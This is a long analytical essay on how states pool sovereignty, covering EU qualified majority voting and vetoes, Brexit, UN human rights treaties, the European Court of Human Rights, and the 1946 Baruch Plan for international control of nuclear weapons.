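The Treaty of Rome provided for majority voting on farm policy and trade from January 1966. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, objected to this and to a Commission plan that would have given the Community its own revenue and its parliament more power over the budget. In the summer of 1965 France stopped attending Council meetings and stayed away for about seven months.

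The governments ended the boycott in January 1966 with the Luxembourg compromise. They agreed that when a state's very important interests were at stake, they would try to find a solution everyone could accept. France added that talks must continue until they found one, and the other five recorded that they disagreed. The compromise never became law, but for years ministers mostly avoided outvoting one another, even where the treaty allowed it.

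In 1982 the other member states finally overrode a British attempt to block a decision on farm prices. Four years later, Britain and the other member states signed the Single European Act, which extended majority voting to most of the laws needed for a single market.

About 80% of EU legislation now passes by qualified majority, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. A Commission proposal needs the votes of at least 55% of the member states, or 15 of the 27. Those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population, about 293 million of roughly 450 million.

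States can block a proposal in two ways. Any 13 states can block it, because the remaining 14 are too few to pass it. The 13 smallest have only about a tenth of the EU's population. A smaller group can also block it if it has at least four members and more than 35% of the population, or about 158 million people. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47%, but they still need a fourth state to join them, even one as small as Malta, which has about half a million people.

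An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A proposal that does not come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief needs the support of 20 states instead of 15. CVCE notes that a group too small to block a proposal can still get the vote postponed for more talks if it has 55% of the states or population needed to block.

Ministers usually look for a compromise before they vote, and outvoting a state on a sensitive matter can backfire. In September 2015 they voted to distribute 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece among the members, outvoting Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Romania. The decision was binding, and Hungary and Slovakia challenged it in court and lost, but Hungary still took nobody. By the end, members had relocated only about 35,000 of the 160,000 people planned under this and a related scheme.

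### The vetoes that remain

Decisions on tax, foreign policy, new members and the seven-year budget still require unanimity, so each government can use its veto as leverage on unrelated matters. In 2022 Hungary blocked a minimum tax on large companies for about six months, then accepted it as part of a deal that also covered its frozen EU funds.

The war in Ukraine has made the veto more contentious. The EU froze about €200 billion of Russian central bank assets in 2022, but had to renew the decision unanimously every six months, so a single government could have released the money. On 12 December 2025, member states made the freeze indefinite using Article 122, a treaty provision for economic emergencies that requires only a qualified majority. The vote was 25 to 2, according to LaPresse's *EU countries give green light to indefinite freeze on Russian assets* (2025). Ending the freeze now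 also takes a qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission, according to Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025). A single state can therefore no longer release the assets by refusing to renew the freeze.

Critics doubt that this was legal. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is primarily a foreign policy measure, so the members had no right to adopt it by majority. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly stated on record that it should not set a precedent. The European Parliament has no vote under Article 122, and had already sued over its use for defence loans.

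After freezing the assets, the members disagreed about using them to finance a loan to Ukraine. Most of the money is in Belgium, which feared Russian retaliation. Belgium had no veto, but at a summit a week later the others chose not to overrule it, according to the Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets*. They agreed to borrow €90 billion instead. Borrowing required unanimity, so they won over Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic by exempting them from liability.

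IEP@BU's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* prematurely described these decisions as a turning point, on the grounds that Hungary and its allies had chosen not to obstruct the majority. Those countries had no veto over the freeze, and Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, later blocked the €90 billion loan over a pipeline dispute.

Orbán lost an election in April 2026, and in June the members renewed their economic sanctions on Russia for twelve months instead of the usual six. But Orbán's obstruction had evidently been only part of the problem. Bulgaria was already blocking the next package, according to ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026). By July governments had weakened that package in disputes over Russian fish, travel visas and an oil price cap, as Jozwiak reported in *EU's 'Swiss Cheese' Russian Sanctions Package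 Exposes Persistent Divisions*.

In September eleven members, including Germany, France and Spain, called for limits on foreign policy vetoes. They wanted governments to abstain instead of blocking decisions, and to stop linking those decisions to unrelated disputes. They also wanted to explore a treaty clause that allows a switch to majority voting. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*, using the clause requires a unanimous decision, and the clause excludes military matters. EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026) adds that a national parliament can stop the switch, and that many smaller members regard the veto as their last defence against larger ones.

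Some vetoes are not in the treaties. BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?* (2026) points out that the treaties do not require unanimity at the intermediate stages of membership talks. Member governments added that requirement in the rules for each negotiation.

The latest deadlock is over the budget for 2028 to 2034, though the EU's spending is only about 1% of its members' combined income. The Commission proposed nearly €2 trillion. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' summits, cut this to about €1.78 trillion, but a summit on 26 and 27 November 2026 ended without a deal. Germany and six other members wanted a smaller budget, while a group of 17 wanted to protect farm and regional spending. Germany also said it would support a deal only if all 27 members shared the cost of a new loan to Ukraine (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026, *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine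 funding*). The leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December.

### Britain's exit

Britain had doubts about pooling sovereignty from the start. In the 1950 parliamentary debate on Schuman's plan, Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, said when asked that he would give up some national sovereignty for a larger union (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, *A Theory of International Organization*, 2019). But the Labour government stayed out of the talks, and Churchill did not take Britain into the Community after returning to power in 1951. Britain joined in 1973, and later opted out of the euro and the passport-free travel area.

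In June 2016 British voters chose to leave the EU by 52% to 48%. In a large poll that day, nearly half of Leave voters said their main reason was that decisions about Britain should be made in Britain. Britain was still on the winning side in most Council votes, but researchers found that it lost about 12% of them from 2009 to 2015, up from under 3% in the previous five years.

Under Article 50 of the EU treaty, in force since 2009, a member can leave two years after giving notice, or later if all members agree. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left on 31 January 2020. The EU did not try to prevent this, which supports Hathaway's argument that states keep their sovereignty because they can leave. However, Britain's official forecaster expects leaving to reduce the country's productivity by about 4% in the long run. EU rules on goods still apply in Northern Ireland, to avoid border checks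 with the Republic of Ireland, although Britain no longer votes on them.

### What made it possible

The founders had several advantages that most groups of states lack. A devastating war had just discredited nationalism in much of western Europe. The United States paid for part of their recovery through the Marshall Plan and encouraged them to unite. It also protected them through NATO, so they could merge their economies without first solving the problem of their own defence. There were only six of them, which made negotiation easier. All six were parliamentary democracies, and Christian Democrats led the governments of France, West Germany and Italy when Schuman made his proposal.

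These conditions occurred together, so it is impossible to tell from one case which of them mattered most. But they were not sufficient. Britain was a democracy, had fought the same war and had the same American protection, yet it stayed out. The six also had all of these advantages in 1954, when France rejected the European army.

Having few members may have mattered mainly at the beginning. The Community grew from six members to 27 while majority voting expanded, which fits Hooghe and Marks's finding that larger organisations pool more sovereignty. Hooghe and colleagues argue that a sense of community matters too, because states with shared norms will sign open-ended agreements whose consequences they cannot foresee, while states without them prefer narrow agreements that spell out each duty. They consider nationalism the main constraint on international authority today. They warn that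 all their evidence comes from a single period when the United States was dominant and there was no world war.

### Bargains or momentum

Scholars disagree about whether governments controlled this process. Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, argued in the 1950s that integration creates its own momentum, which he called spillover. A common market in coal, for example, works badly if transport prices still favour domestic buyers, which creates pressure to integrate transport as well. Companies and unions start lobbying the new institutions, whose officials have their own reasons to seek more power. Later writers in this tradition point to the Court. Three of the six governments opposed direct effect, and none had explicitly agreed to supremacy, but reversing either by treaty would have required all six to agree.

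Andrew Moravcsik argued in *The Choice for Europe* (1998) that governments controlled each major step from the Treaty of Rome to the creation of the euro. In his account, governments first decided what they wanted, based mostly on their producers' economic interests. They then bargained, and those that needed a deal least got the best terms. Finally, they delegated or pooled authority so that each could trust the others to keep their promises. Moravcsik argued that officials like Monnet rarely changed the outcome, and that even de Gaulle's boycott had more to do with French farmers than with national grandeur. Critics who checked his references on de Gaulle argued that many did not support this explanation of the boycott.

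Moravcsik's account is more convincing about the treaties, which governments negotiated for years and sometimes rejected. It also explains why the plan for a European army failed, even though momentum from the coal and steel community should have helped it succeed. It is less able to explain what happened between treaties. Moravcsik had acknowledged in 1993 that the Court's rulings went beyond what most governments had foreseen or wanted. Governments seem to have decided which subjects to hand over, but they did not fully control how much authority they gave up.

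If Haas was right, a modest agency for a dangerous technology could gradually become a strong one, so its founders should concentrate on getting it started. Moravcsik's theory implies that the agency would grow only when its most powerful members expected to gain from each new step. A government that has studied the European case might refuse to join even a modest agency, for fear of what it could become.

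### Bess on the European model

The historian Bess (2022) applies the European precedent to global dangers in *How to Escape the Sovereignty Trap*, a chapter in a book on climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Bess concludes that states can dismantle national sovereignty a little at a time, and that formerly hostile peoples can build lasting institutions when they all benefit.

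Bess does not think the world can simply copy the EU, and gives five reasons. Cultural and political differences, and the gap between rich and poor, are much greater worldwide than within Europe. Globalisation has caused a backlash that brought nationalist leaders to power in many countries. Global bodies that promote cultural ties, such as UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, are weak. Racism and hostility to foreigners are growing.

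The European record suggests two more problems, the first of which is that pooling sovereignty can take decades. Thirty-five years passed between the treaty on coal and steel and the Single European Act, and Bess accordingly treats stronger global institutions as a goal for the late twenty-first century. A danger that arrives sooner would not leave time for trust to build so gradually.

The other problem is that European governments pooled authority over trade, where each could expect to gain and a mistake would cost money, but refused to pool their armies in 1954. After seventy years of cooperation, they still keep the veto in foreign and defence policy. An agreement to limit a weapon, or a technology with military uses, would require rival powers to start by sharing the kind of authority that allies in Europe have been least willing to share.

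## Human rights treaties and the European Court of Human Rights

European Union members accepted a common court partly because each wanted access to the others' markets. Under a human rights treaty, a government promises to treat people on its own territory decently, and in return it gets only the same promise from other governments about people on theirs.

The United Nations human rights treaties are open to every country and impose wide obligations, but the bodies that supervise them can only criticise governments. The European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, created a court where people can sue their own government and win a binding judgment. The court belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU.

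### The United Nations treaties

When the Universal Declaration of Human Rights came to a vote in the UN General Assembly on 10 December 1948, 48 states supported it and none opposed it. The Soviet Union and five other communist members abstained, as did Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The declaration's thirty articles include freedom from torture and the right to education, but it was not a treaty and imposed no legal duties.

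States took until 1966 to agree on treaties that would make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights binding, partly because western and communist governments disagreed about which rights mattered most. They adopted two covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Both came into force in 1976. Researchers usually study them alongside four other treaties, on racial discrimination (1965), discrimination against women (1979), torture (1984) and children (1989). By 2001 each of the six had between 124 and 191 parties.

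Each treaty has a committee of experts. Governments must report to it every few years on their own conduct, and the committee questions their representatives and publishes its criticisms. Under an optional protocol to the covenant on civil and political rights, people who have failed to get a remedy in their national courts can also complain to that covenant's committee. But Hill (2018), in *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, points out that these committees have limited capacity to gather information and no legal authority to issue binding decisions.

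Governments seem to distinguish between accepting a duty and accepting supervision of it. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) compared how often countries with good and bad records had joined each treaty, counting every country once for each year in the data. Among fairly democratic countries, 49% of those with the best ratings for torture and 51% of those with the worst had ratified the Convention against Torture. Article 21 of that convention is optional and lets other parties file complaints against a state that accepts it. The acceptance rate was 42% among the countries with the best ratings and 2% among those with the worst.

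### Why states rarely enforce each other's promises

Reciprocity does little to enforce human rights treaties, because no state gains by torturing people in response to another state's torture. Hathaway adds that there are no market pressures to enforce them either, as there can be in monetary affairs, where a government that breaks the rules may scare off investors.

Other governments could cut aid or impose sanctions, but doing so also harms their own interests. Cronin (2003), in *Institutions for the Common Good*, notes that protecting foreigners diverts resources from a state's own security without much political benefit at home. The treaties let governments bring cases against one another, but governments almost never do. The responsibility to protect, a principle that UN members endorsed in 2005, covers only mass atrocities.

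Governments have still repeatedly promised to protect people in other countries: religious minorities in 1648, royal families after the Napoleonic Wars, national minorities after the First World War and individual citizens after the Second. Cronin argues that leading states do this to preserve a political order they favour. This may explain their general promises, but it is less clear why any of them would take on the burden of enforcing one in a particular case. If human rights treaties change behaviour, the pressure to comply probably has to come from inside the countries bound by them.

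### Do the UN treaties change behaviour?

The first large studies found that human rights treaties did not improve states' conduct. Hathaway used data on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the share of women in parliament. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better ratings than those that had not, but this advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for war, income, democracy, population and other influences, including each country's rating the year before. No treaty was reliably associated with better conduct, and several appeared to be associated with worse conduct. Full democracies were an exception, as there was some evidence that they had better practices after ratifying.

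Hathaway suggested that ratifying a treaty brings praise to a government and reduces the pressure on it to make difficult reforms. If nobody checks whether it complies, it can keep the praise without changing its behaviour.

The evidence that the treaties did harm was weak, though. The result for the Genocide Convention was statistically significant only when the model allowed for fixed differences between countries, and the result for the Convention against Torture only when it did not. Hathaway also acknowledged that countries with worse practices might be more likely to ratify, or that outsiders might learn more about abuses in countries that had ratified. The second possibility could explain why parties to the European Convention had worse ratings for fair trials than the model predicted, since its court exposes unfair trials.

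Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They used annual reports from the US State Department and Amnesty International, a campaign group, to score each state from 1 (systematic repression of the whole population) to 5 (political imprisonment and torture were rare). States that had ratified more of six human rights treaties tended to have slightly worse scores than the model otherwise predicted. Ratification was also associated with worse scores when each treaty was tested separately, though the result for the treaty on racial discrimination was not statistically significant. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

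The same study found better conduct in countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this the "paradox of empty promises". Governments sign treaties they do not intend to keep, but signing helps make human rights a standard that campaigners can hold them to. In their main model, about 1,400 more memberships would offset the apparent harm from ratifying all six treaties, and the average country had about 500. However, the count included international non-governmental organisations of all kinds, so the result may partly reflect how open a society is.

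Simmons thought these studies lacked a theory of where treaties should matter. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2012) explains the theory in the original 2009 book. The people with most reason to enforce a treaty are those whose rights it protects. They will organise if they have something to gain and some chance of success. In a stable democracy they already have most of these rights, and in a stable dictatorship protest is too dangerous. Treaties should therefore have most effect in the countries in between, where a ratified treaty can put a right on the political agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court and help a movement recruit.

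The book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* combined statistics with case studies of torture in Chile and Israel and women's rights in Japan and Colombia. It found that ratifying human rights treaties led to better practices on average, especially in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Its measures included fair trials, torture, child labour and the ratio of girls to boys in primary schools.

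Simmons later tested one link in this argument by asking opinion leaders in the United States and Colombia whether their country should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. A random half also read that the Convention against Torture, which their country had ratified, outlawed such abuse. The survey results suggested that people who know about a treaty commitment hold their government to it.

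This kind of enforcement works only if people know that a government is harming them and can do something about it. It would be much less useful against a secret weapons programme, because the people at risk might never find out, and many would live in other countries.

### How better reporting hid improvement

The studies that found no benefit from treaties relied heavily on annual human rights reports. Fariss (2014) argued in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* that these reports had become stricter. Monitors looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and counted more acts as abuse, so a country that behaved as before could get a worse score. In the 1960s and 1970s, for example, Amnesty International concentrated on political prisoners, and did not document forced disappearances in Guatemala until 1976. In a 1999 French case, the European Court of Human Rights said it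 might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously considered only inhuman and degrading.

Fariss tested this by comparing two statistical models. Both estimated a government's respect for human rights, which researchers cannot observe directly, from thirteen datasets. Eight came from human rights reports. The other five were records of events such as mass killings and political executions, and researchers update these records as new evidence appears. The first model assumed that a given level of abuse always produced the same score. The second let the standard in the reports change from year to year and used the event records as a fixed point of comparison.

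The second model fitted the data better. It showed conditions getting worse until the late 1970s and then improving, whereas the first showed little change. Parties to the Convention against Torture had appeared to treat people worse than other states did, but with the second model they appeared to treat them better. The new estimate was only marginally distinguishable from zero, but it was clearly different from the old one. A follow-up article, *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, found that ratifying human rights treaties more generally was also associated with better treatment.

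The political scientists Cingranelli and Filippov dispute the trend. They object mainly that it depends on the records of mass killing. If governments killed fewer people but tortured as many as before, the model could wrongly register this as a change in reporting standards. Fariss replied that they had provided little evidence for their view. The original article shows that the old scores were not a neutral measure. This undermines the claim that treaties make governments worse, but the article is less conclusive about how much governments have improved.

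The selection problem remains, as it does in studies of the Geneva Conventions and the International Criminal Court. With human rights treaties, it can distort results in either direction. For example, a government that plans to keep torturing people may ratify a treaty to deflect criticism, which makes the treaty look harmful. Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, treated joining and obeying a treaty as connected decisions. They found that governments with poor records were more willing to ratify when their own courts were too weak to enforce the treaty. Researchers can control for a country's income or level of democracy, but they cannot observe what its government planned to do.

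The UN treaties probably help somewhat where citizens can organise and courts are receptive to their claims, but there is no good reason to think they restrain a secure dictatorship.

### Why new democracies wanted a court

Ten western European states founded the Council of Europe in 1949, and its members signed the European Convention on Human Rights in Rome on 4 November 1950. The Convention protects mainly civil and political rights, such as the right to a fair trial and freedom of expression. The hardest issue in the negotiations was who would enforce it.

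Moravcsik (2000), in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, examined which governments supported binding enforcement, under which every member would have to accept the jurisdiction of a court and individuals would have an automatic right to complain. The supporters were Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany, which Moravcsik classed as new democracies, and Belgium, an established democracy that changed its position late in the talks. Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden were opposed, as were Greece and Turkey, which were not secure democracies. Luxembourg abstained. Britain's opposition does not fit the theory that powerful states impose human rights on others, or the theory that the most committed democracies spread their ideals. Under either theory, Britain should have led the supporters.

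Moravcsik's explanation was lock-in. A government that accepts a human rights court risks losing cases, but it also makes it harder for any successor to dismantle democracy. That protection was worth the risk for Italian or German leaders who feared a return of fascism or a communist takeover. A British government had much less to fear from its successors, so it would have taken the same risk for little benefit.

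The supporters did not get their way, as the final text made both the court's jurisdiction and individuals' right to complain optional. The court did not begin work until 1959. Hill points out that governments' later decisions fit the theory less well. Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands had accepted the court's jurisdiction by 1955, and even Britain did so in 1966, while Italy waited until 1973 and France until 1974. A government that wants to bind its successors has to accept the court's jurisdiction, because supporting a court in negotiations does not bind them.

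Hill therefore tested lock-in on governments' actual decisions to accept the European court and its counterpart in the Americas, and found strong evidence that they joined to commit themselves to democracy. The pattern was different for the UN covenant on civil and political rights, which protects nearly the same rights but has no court. This fits the lock-in explanation, because a treaty that nobody can enforce would do little to bind a future government.

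Many post-communist countries became democracies just as the Council of Europe was making its court compulsory. They also wanted to join the EU, which expected candidates to accept the Convention, so binding their successors may not have been their only motive for accepting it.

Lock-in also has limits, because the Convention cannot stop a government from leaving. After army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden brought a case against the new regime, and the commission that then screened complaints found that the regime was torturing prisoners. The Convention helped isolate the officers, but Greece left the Council of Europe in December 1969 to avoid suspension and returned in 1974, after the regime had collapsed.

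### How a complaint becomes a judgment

Since a reform in 1998, every member state has had to accept the court's jurisdiction and let individuals bring complaints against it. The court has one judge for each member state. The state nominates three candidates, and an assembly of parliamentarians from all the member states elects one for a single nine-year term. No government can therefore block an appointment on its own, the way the United States has at the World Trade Organization.

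The case of John Hirst, a British prisoner convicted of manslaughter, shows how a complaint proceeds. British law barred almost all convicted prisoners from voting. Hirst challenged this in the British courts first, because the European Court considers only complaints that national courts have had a chance to put right. He lost in the High Court in 2001 and applied to the European Court in Strasbourg. Applicants now have four months from the final national decision to apply.

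A single judge can reject an application that clearly does not meet the conditions, and most applications fail at this stage. Three judges can decide routine cases, while seven hear more difficult ones. Hirst won before seven judges in 2004. Britain then asked for a rehearing before the Grand Chamber of seventeen judges, which ruled against it by 12 votes to 5 in October 2005. The majority held that an automatic ban on all convicted prisoners, whatever their crime or sentence, violated the right to free elections.

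The court can order a state to pay compensation, but it cannot strike down a national law. Judgments go to the Committee of Ministers, on which every member government has a seat. The losing state must put things right for the applicant as far as possible and prevent similar violations, and the committee keeps the case open until it is satisfied that the state has done both. The committee can also decide, by a two-thirds vote, to ask the court whether a state has failed to comply. It first did this in 2017 with Azerbaijan, and did it again in 2022 with Turkey, which had kept the philanthropist Osman Kavala in prison despite a judgment calling for his release. The court ruled against Turkey again, but Turkey still did not release him.

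Britain resisted the Hirst judgment for more than a decade. In February 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban on prisoners voting. The government eventually offered to let prisoners vote while on temporary release, which it expected to affect about 100 people at a time. The Committee of Ministers accepted this and closed the case in 2018.

This was a modest result for thirteen years of supervision. Britain never formally rejected the court's authority, but it paid no fine and kept almost all of its ban. Unlike the EU, the Council of Europe pays its members no large subsidies from which it could deduct a fine.

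### How much leeway states keep

The court gives governments a "margin of appreciation", or some freedom to decide how to apply a right in their own country. In a leading case of 1976, it upheld Britain's seizure of copies of a schoolbook that discussed sex, reasoning that European countries had no common standard of morals and that national authorities were better placed to judge what local conditions required.

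The margin is usually wide in matters such as religion, morals and economic policy, and narrower where most member states take the same approach or the matter concerns an intimate part of a person's life. States may not weigh the ban on torture against other aims. In the Hirst case, the judges accepted that the margin on voting was wide but decided that a blanket ban on prisoners voting went beyond it. In 2012 they upheld an Italian law that removed the vote only from people with longer sentences.

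Critics object that the margin of appreciation makes rights depend on where people live, and that governments cannot easily predict how much discretion it will give them. But imposing a single answer on 46 countries would probably lead to many more disputes like the one over prisoners' votes. The margin lets the court concentrate on governments whose practices differ greatly from those of other members.

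### How well governments comply

Moravcsik quotes two legal scholars who judged in 1997 that the court's rulings were "as effective as those of any domestic court". Governments had changed their laws on subjects including wiretapping, military discipline and the treatment of prisoners. When the court ruled in 1999 against Britain's ban on gay people in the armed forces, the government immediately said it would comply.

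That assessment now looks too generous, because at the end of 2024 states had still not fully implemented about 3,900 of the Court's judgments, not counting those against Russia. These included nearly half of the previous decade's leading judgments, those that reveal a new problem in a country's law or practice. Some were recent, and others required slow reforms to prisons or courts, so an open case does not necessarily mean that a government has refused to act.

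Governments comply for their own reasons, according to Cambridge Blog's *The Unmet Potential of Regional Human Rights Courts* (2014). Some use a ruling to advance a policy they already want. In Argentina, the Kirchner governments used rulings of the Inter-American Court to help overturn amnesties and pardons for members of the former military regime. Others obey part of a ruling to show their commitment to human rights, as Colombia did under President Álvaro Uribe. Partial compliance often means paying the victim without changing the law or practice.

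### Effects on countries that were not in court

A judgment binds only the state that lost the case, though other governments can see that they might be next. In 1981, the court ruled that the United Kingdom could not criminalise sex between men in Northern Ireland. Ireland and Cyprus had similar laws but kept them until after they had lost cases of their own.

In *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change*, Helfer and Voeten (2014) investigated whether this delay was typical. They matched the court's rulings on the rights of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people with changes in national laws across the Council of Europe. Europe was becoming more tolerant anyway, so laws might have changed without the court. To account for this, they also tracked policies affecting these rights that the court had not ruled on.

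They found that a judgment against one country substantially increased the chance that others would change their policies. The effect was largest in countries where public acceptance was low, but where national courts could use the ruling to overturn a law or the government was not ideologically opposed. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *When Rulings On Human Rights Work* (2013), Voeten explained that secular governments in tolerant countries tended to change their laws without the court, while religious and nationalist governments tended to resist its rulings. The court made the most difference in countries between these extremes, especially in eastern and southern Europe.

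This resembles Simmons's finding about the UN treaties, in that international law seems to have most effect on governments that could go either way. The study may also provide some of the best evidence that the court is effective, because it concerns states that had not yet lost a case and were under no direct order to change. But it covers only one set of rights, during a period when opinion was moving in the court's favour, so it does not show that the court could have changed policy against the general trend.

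### Russia's expulsion

Russia joined the Council of Europe in 1996, despite doubts about its readiness and its war in Chechnya. Supporters hoped that membership would encourage reform. It did let Russians take complaints to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and they soon brought more cases than the citizens of almost any other member. According to a 2014 post on Cambridge Blog, Russia regularly complied with parts of the court's rulings. It often paid compensation, for example, but did not properly investigate killings by its forces in Chechnya. In 2015 Russia passed a law that let its constitutional court declare Strasbourg judgments unenforceable.

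The other members were reluctant to expel Russia. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the parliamentary assembly suspended the voting rights of its Russian members. Russia responded by withholding its budget contributions from 2017, and the assembly let the Russian delegation return with full rights in 2019. The members expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and a day after Russia announced that it would leave. Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention six months later, as the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022) records.

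The court can still rule on anything Russia did before 16 September 2022. In July 2025 it found Russia responsible for widespread violations in Ukraine and for shooting down a Malaysian airliner in 2014. According to the Council of Europe's *European Court to hear case of ten Ukrainian children in care* (2026), it has also agreed to hear a case about ten children who were in care in Crimea in 2014 and were allegedly made to become Russian and put up for adoption. Russia no longer takes part in the proceedings or carries out the judgments, but the judgments leave an official record that people could use in later claims for compensation.

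Expulsion is the heaviest penalty the Council of Europe has, but it mainly harms people who need the court. More than 140 million people in Russia can no longer complain to the court about anything their government does. The threat also deters a government only to the extent that it values membership, and Russia's government had already accepted much greater losses by invading Ukraine.

### The dispute over migration

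The court now faces a challenge from some of its more law-abiding members. The Convention says little about migration, but it protects everyone on a state's territory. Since 1989 the court has held that a government may not send people, whatever they have done, to a country where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. It also weighs the right to family life against a government's reasons for deporting someone, such as a foreign criminal whose children live in the country.

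On 22 May 2025 the leaders of nine states published an open letter arguing that the court had sometimes extended the Convention too far. Italy and Denmark led the group, and Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland joined them. The nine leaders wanted more freedom to expel foreign criminals and to respond when hostile states push migrants across their borders. Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general, replied that the court must not be used as a weapon, either against governments or by them.

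The campaign grew over the rest of the year. In October, Britain's Conservative Party promised to leave the Convention if it returned to power. Twenty-seven of the 46 members, including Britain's Labour government, signed a statement in December that called for interpreting inhuman treatment more narrowly and giving more weight to the seriousness of a person's crimes in cases about family life.

All 46 members then negotiated a common position, the Chişinău Declaration, which they adopted on 15 May 2026. Jha (2026), in *Soft Words, Hard Borders*, writes that "in strictly legal terms" the declaration changes nothing, because it creates no new obligations and does not amend the Convention. The judges remain free to decide cases as before, but they now know what all the governments have said they want.

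Governments have continued to test the Convention's limits. One plan is to set up "return hubs", centres outside the EU for people with no right to stay in it. Berset has insisted that these hubs must comply with the Convention and has offered the Council of Europe's help (Council of Europe, *Alain Berset calls for "return hubs" to be compatible*, 2026). On 17 November he was still warning governments not to erode migrants' rights (Euronews, *Council of Europe chief warns against eroding migrant human rights*, 2026).

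The dispute results partly from lock-in. Austria, Belgium and Italy supported binding enforcement in 1950, when their governments wanted to protect democracy from future extremists. The leaders who signed the 2025 letter were elected democrats, and they objected to deportation rulings that the founders could hardly have foreseen. A court strong enough to restrain a future dictator will also restrain ordinary governments, on subjects nobody discussed when their countries joined.

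Members have few ways to correct the court if they think it has gone too far. Amending the Convention normally requires every member to ratify the change, so one government can block it. Leaving takes only six months' notice, but it means giving up the whole Convention to escape a few rulings. The World Trade Organization has a similar problem, and the United States responded by disabling its appeals body. European governments have so far put pressure on the judges through a declaration, which leaves the court working but may make it more cautious.

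## International control of nuclear and chemical weapons

Victims can rarely expose a secret weapons programme, so agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons depend on verification through inspections, measurements and compulsory reports. Most states have opened their nuclear plants and chemical factories to foreign inspectors, but they have been much less willing to let anyone punish a state caught breaking the rules. The first proposal for international control of nuclear weapons went further on both inspection and punishment than anything since.

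### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to chair a committee on atomic energy. A group of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, drafted the committee's report. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, most of the ideas came from Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb.

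They saw that peaceful and military nuclear work overlap. A reactor that generates power also makes plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a bomb. A treaty that only outlawed bombs would therefore leave every country with a nuclear industry close to having a bomb. According to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan for Atomic Weapons*, the report concluded that agreements of that kind offered no prospect of security. Inspectors would have to watch every plant in every country and guess what its owners intended, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers doing police work.

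The consultants proposed giving the dangerous work to an international authority that would own the uranium and run the plants. Only the authority could lawfully enrich uranium, so any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, and inspectors would no longer have to guess at intentions. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that a state that seized the ones on its territory would not gain a monopoly and its rivals would have time to react.

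Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the consultants' main idea. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could research atomic explosives, so that it would always know more than any country that might cheat. Baruch estimated that a country seizing one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

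Baruch also wanted punishment to be certain. States would agree in advance on penalties for five offences, which included possessing a bomb, separating material for one and obstructing the authority. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto action by the Security Council, so Baruch demanded an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Delegates applauded the speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*. Acheson later wrote that the promise of sure punishment added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly rule out Soviet acceptance. He seems right, because punishing a great power would have meant war under any voting rules.

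### Control first or disarmament first

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal five days later. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington that the proposal would "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and require states to destroy the bombs they had. Gromyko's draft set a deadline of three months after the treaty took effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and governments would work out international controls separately.

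The American plan had the opposite order. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over everything it knew only when a system of control was working and the penalties were in place.

The order of disarmament and international control determined which side bore the risk. If disarmament came first, the United States would destroy its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building some. If control came first, the Soviet Union would open its territory to foreigners and give up its own research while the United States stayed armed. Baruch offered to proceed in stages, the usual solution to such a problem, but left the stages for later negotiation. Stages could not have removed the whole imbalance, because American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after the last one was gone.

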